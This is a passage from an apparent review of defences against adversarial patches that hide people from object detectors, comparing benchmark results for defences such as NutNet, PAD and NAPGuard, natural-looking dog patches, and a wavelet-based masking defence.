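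The last two defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, are certified. ObjectSeeker runs the detector on many copies of the image with different parts blanked out, so that some copies are free of the patch. Its guarantee does not depend on what the patch shows, which is an advantage when patches look natural. But the guarantee covers only a stated number and size of patches, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of patches. Zheng and colleagues tested the certified defences only against T-SEA, an unconstrained patch. With one patch, ObjectSeeker raised YOLOv3's AP from 32.20% to 69.16%, while NutNet, which has no guarantee, raised it to 87.42%.

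### Average and worst-case protection

The table shows the AP for people under hiding attacks with each of the best defences and with the fastest one. The worst case is the lowest AP across all the detectors and attacks. Without a defence, the detectors average 92.70% AP on clean images.

| Defence | Mean AP | Worst-case AP | AP on clean images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.53% | 55.79% | 89.41% | 71 ms |
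| PAD | 76.12% | 40.99% | 91.41% | about 32 s |
| NAPGuard | 75.94% | 46.93% | 92.68% | 459 ms |
| LGS | 71.58% | 29.55% | 86.64% | 832 ms |
| SAC | 60.88% | 20.62% | 92.70% | 44 ms |

The top three defences are almost equal on average, but NutNet has the best worst case by about nine points and is much faster than the other two. PAD is far too slow for live video. However, NutNet sometimes masks ordinary background, and on clean images it lowers YOLOv7's AP from 95.58% to 87.20%.

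The typical gain from the best defences is probably closer to 25 points of AP than to the 46 or so implied by the paper's undefended figure of 30.74%. Zheng and colleagues also list separate results for five attacks, including both kinds of dog. These average 51.9% without a defence and 76.5% with NutNet, which is almost exactly NutNet's overall mean. The defended means therefore seem to include weak patches that the undefended figure leaves out.

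### Why the best patch finder was not the best defence

NAPGuard located patches more accurately than any other defence, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating patches. Against the Pomeranian patches, NAPGuard's masks had an intersection over union of 35.01% with the true patches, compared with 13.04% for NutNet's. The detectors' AP was 74.01% with NAPGuard and 81.32% with NutNet.

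Intersection over union can give the same score to two different mistakes. A mask that covers the whole patch plus an area of background four times the patch's size scores 20%, and so does a mask that covers a fifth of the patch and no background. The first removes the attack completely and may leave enough of the person for the detector to find, while the second leaves most of the pattern in place.

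Masking too much can damage an image even when the AP for people stays high. *False Positives Matter*, a 2026 conference paper by Jing, Wang and colleagues, shows PAD, NutNet and Jedi erasing faces and shop windows from street scenes. A detector may still find the pedestrians, but the image is of little use for anything else.

Their results also conflict with NutNet's first place in the benchmark. Faster R-CNN scored worse with NutNet than with no defence against eight of 11 patches, whereas PAD helped against all 11. Jing and Wang are also PAD's first two authors, so they are not neutral, but the disagreement is too large to ignore.

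SATED, a proposed defence, asks a multimodal language model which parts of the image do not fit the scene. Segment Anything then outlines those parts and a diffusion model repaints them. With this defence, Faster R-CNN's AP was at least 90.1% against every patch tested. The approach suits natural-looking patches in principle, because even a perfectly drawn dog is out of place on a coat. It might also erase a harmless dog print, but that would matter little to a system that only looks for people.

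### Are natural-looking patches harder to stop?

In the benchmark, defences gained much less against the dogs than against other patches. The table gives AP in percent, with each patch tested on the detector it was made for:

| Patch | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA (unconstrained) | 36.57 | 48.79 | 79.21 | 73.55 | 68.03 |
| Thys and colleagues (unconstrained) | 33.89 | 52.37 | 74.36 | 68.36 | 72.32 |
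| GAN dog | 73.48 | 73.47 | 81.26 | 83.15 | 80.50 |
| Diffusion Pomeranian | 71.23 | 71.42 | 74.01 | 84.59 | 81.32 |

The gains were small because the GAN dog patches were weak, and a defence can only restore detections that a patch has removed. Without any defence, the dog patches left AP at 73.48%, about the same as a plain grey square did on some detectors in Hu and colleagues' tests.

A more informative measure is the share of the lost AP that each defence recovers, with the clean average of 92.70% as the target. PAD recovers 59% of the loss from the patch of Thys and colleagues and 62% of the loss from the Pomeranian. NutNet recovers 65% and 47% respectively, NAPGuard 69% and 13%, and SAC 31% and 1%. The Pomeranian is therefore a serious problem for NAPGuard and SAC, which learned from examples of patches, but hardly any for PAD, which did not. The pattern is similar but less extreme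 for the GAN dog, where PAD recovers 50% and NAPGuard 40%.

### Frequency or unfamiliarity?

Earlier researchers held that natural-looking patches are hard to defend against because a patch's adversarial content lies mostly in its fine detail, or high frequencies, and the fine detail of a natural-looking patch resembles its surroundings. Zheng and colleagues plotted the frequency content of patches from five attacks and found little difference at high frequencies between the patches that looked like dogs and the others.

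They then used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to measure how much the patches differ. Among the patches made for Faster R-CNN, the three that do not look natural had an average FID of 67 from one another and 157 from the two dog patches. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from the data distribution, because a defence that has learned what patches usually look like will miss one that looks different.

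Their figures do not show that the dog patches pass for ordinary images, and by FID the dogs are unusual both as patches and as photographs. In the supplementary results for Faster R-CNN, the dogs had FIDs of 156 and 159 from clean images, while the other three patches were closer, at 91 to 127.

TC-EGA is an exception that supports this reading. It also searches a generator's latent space, but its textures do not look natural. Its patch for YOLOv2 was far from the other two unnatural patches, with FIDs of 142 and 163, and it evaded NAPGuard well, holding AP to 47.48%. A patch can therefore be unfamiliar to a defence without looking natural. The evidence is thin, because each attack contributed only one patch per detector and FID is meant for comparing large collections of images.

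### Training on more varied patches

If unfamiliarity is the problem, more varied training data should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on part of their dataset and tested them against seven attacks. AP rose by 15.09 points on average.

The gain against the dogs was smaller, about eight points. The largest gain, about 29 points, was against two attacks left out of the training data, although much of it came from SAC, whose AP against one of them rose from 4.17% to 71.29%. That result alone contributes more than three of the 15.09 points.

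Neither of the two unseen attacks makes natural-looking patches. The same dogs appeared in the training and test images, on different people. The experiment therefore shows that a defence can learn to recognise particular dogs, but it does not show that the defence would recognise a new dog, let alone a natural-looking patch with another subject.

Additional data can also make detection worse if it covers too few kinds of patch. Retraining NAPGuard on Apricot, an older set of 1,011 images, lowered its AP against one of the unseen attacks from 52.21% to 43.85%, while the new dataset raised it to 73.16%.

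Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, measured how much patch detection depends on having seen the patch before. They extracted features from each image with a pretrained network and trained a simple classifier to decide whether the image contained a patch. The best combination of features and classifier was about 99% accurate when tested on the same patch it was trained on. When they trained on one patch and tested on nine others, the best accuracy fell to 79.9% on COCO images and 76.9% on ImageNet images.

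A convolutional network with the AdaBoost classifier performed best on familiar patches, but a vision transformer with a linear classifier performed best on unfamiliar ones. A defence chosen for its score on familiar patches may therefore be the wrong choice for unfamiliar ones. The best method's average accuracy on COCO ranged from 73% to 86%, depending on the training patch.

These figures measure patch detection rather than person detection, and the patches were made to fool image classifiers. Training on a single patch is also a harsher test than most defences face. Even so, the drop of about 20 points fits the benchmark's finding that trained defences rely on having seen similar patches in training.

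Retraining the detector has a similar limit. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes repeatedly training YOLOv10 on patches, then making new patches to attack the retrained detector. Each round of training helps, but the detector only partly recovers its accuracy against the newer patches.

### Printed patches

Zheng and colleagues tested printed patches at three distances, five light levels and angles up to 90 degrees to either side. The attacks weakened with distance and in brighter light, and brighter light also improved the defences. The defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of straight ahead, where the patch is most fully visible. AP there was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles.

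The ranking of defences changed as well. PAD did worse than many others because it often misidentified people as patches. NAPGuard and LGS removed the patch in the examples shown. Defences that did well on digital images generally did well on printed patches too.

The test had 540 frames, or 18 per patch type, spread over all those distances, light levels and angles. That is enough to show broad trends, but not how the conditions combine. The paper also doesn't report results for the natural-looking patches separately. A test on AdvT-shirt-1K, the dataset of people in shirts with natural-looking patches, could provide those results.

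### A defence based on wavelets

Most defences in the benchmark are weaker against attacks adapted to them. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence designed with such attacks in mind. It searches for regions with unusually strong contrast at any of several scales and blurs them before the image reaches the detector.

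The program converts the image to grey and divides it into blocks of two by two pixels. If the top row of a block has values *a* and *b* and the bottom row *c* and *d*, the strength of its detail is

$$S=\tfrac12\sqrt{(b+d-a-c)^2+(c+d-a-b)^2+(a+d-b-c)^2}.$$

The three terms respond to differences between left and right, top and bottom, and the two diagonals. A uniform block scores zero, and a block with 0.4 in the left column and 0.6 in the right scores 0.2. The program averages these scores over neighbouring blocks and marks a region if the average exceeds 0.17. It repeats the calculation on coarser versions of the image, for up to three scales in all, and adjusts the threshold for each scale.

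Large and small people need different masking scales, so the program runs the detector on the original image and on versions masked at one, two and three scales, then merges the boxes from all four runs. This takes 56.8 ms per image, compared with 22.5 ms for the detector alone. Faint patterns get past the mask, so Zhang and colleagues combine it with a Faster R-CNN adversarially trained against small pixel changes.

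Zhang and colleagues tested this combination on five of Hu and colleagues' original natural-looking patches. AP ranged from 89.62% to 92.67%, against 96.12% on clean images. The patches were not adapted to the defence, as Hu and colleagues had made them five years earlier, four for YOLO detectors and one for an ordinary Faster R-CNN. In the original tests, three of the four YOLO patches had almost no more effect on Faster R-CNN than a grey square. Zhang and colleagues report no scores for the five patches without the defence, so it is unclear how much of the high AP is due to the defence.

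The adaptive tests used other patterns. With the mask, AP was 88.00% against an unconstrained patch made with the method of Thys and colleagues, compared with 55.46% for adversarial training alone. Against a patch on a deforming T-shirt, the figures were 62.04% and 9.59%. The mask therefore helps against bold patterns even when the attacker knows about it.

The hardest pattern in these tests was AdvCaT, which covers a person's clothes in natural-looking camouflage. With the full defence, AP was 54.64%, compared with 39.59% for adversarial training alone. On another detector, FCOS, AP with the full defence was only 31.77%. The AdvCaT test was the closest Zhang and colleagues came to testing natural-looking patterns adapted to their defence, though the camouflage covers far more of the body than a picture of a dog on the chest.

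In videos of people wearing AdvCaT clothes that had not been adapted to the defence, the mask alone gave an AP of only 18.95%, while adversarial training alone gave 100%. Against a bolder clothing texture, the mask alone reached 85.94%. So the mask mostly missed the camouflage, and the defence relied on adversarial training to counter it. The same may be true of the dog patches, although the frequency plots of Zheng and colleagues suggest that a dog's fine detail resembles that of bolder patches, in which case the mask should catch it. Testing the dog patches against each half of the defence separately would show which is right.
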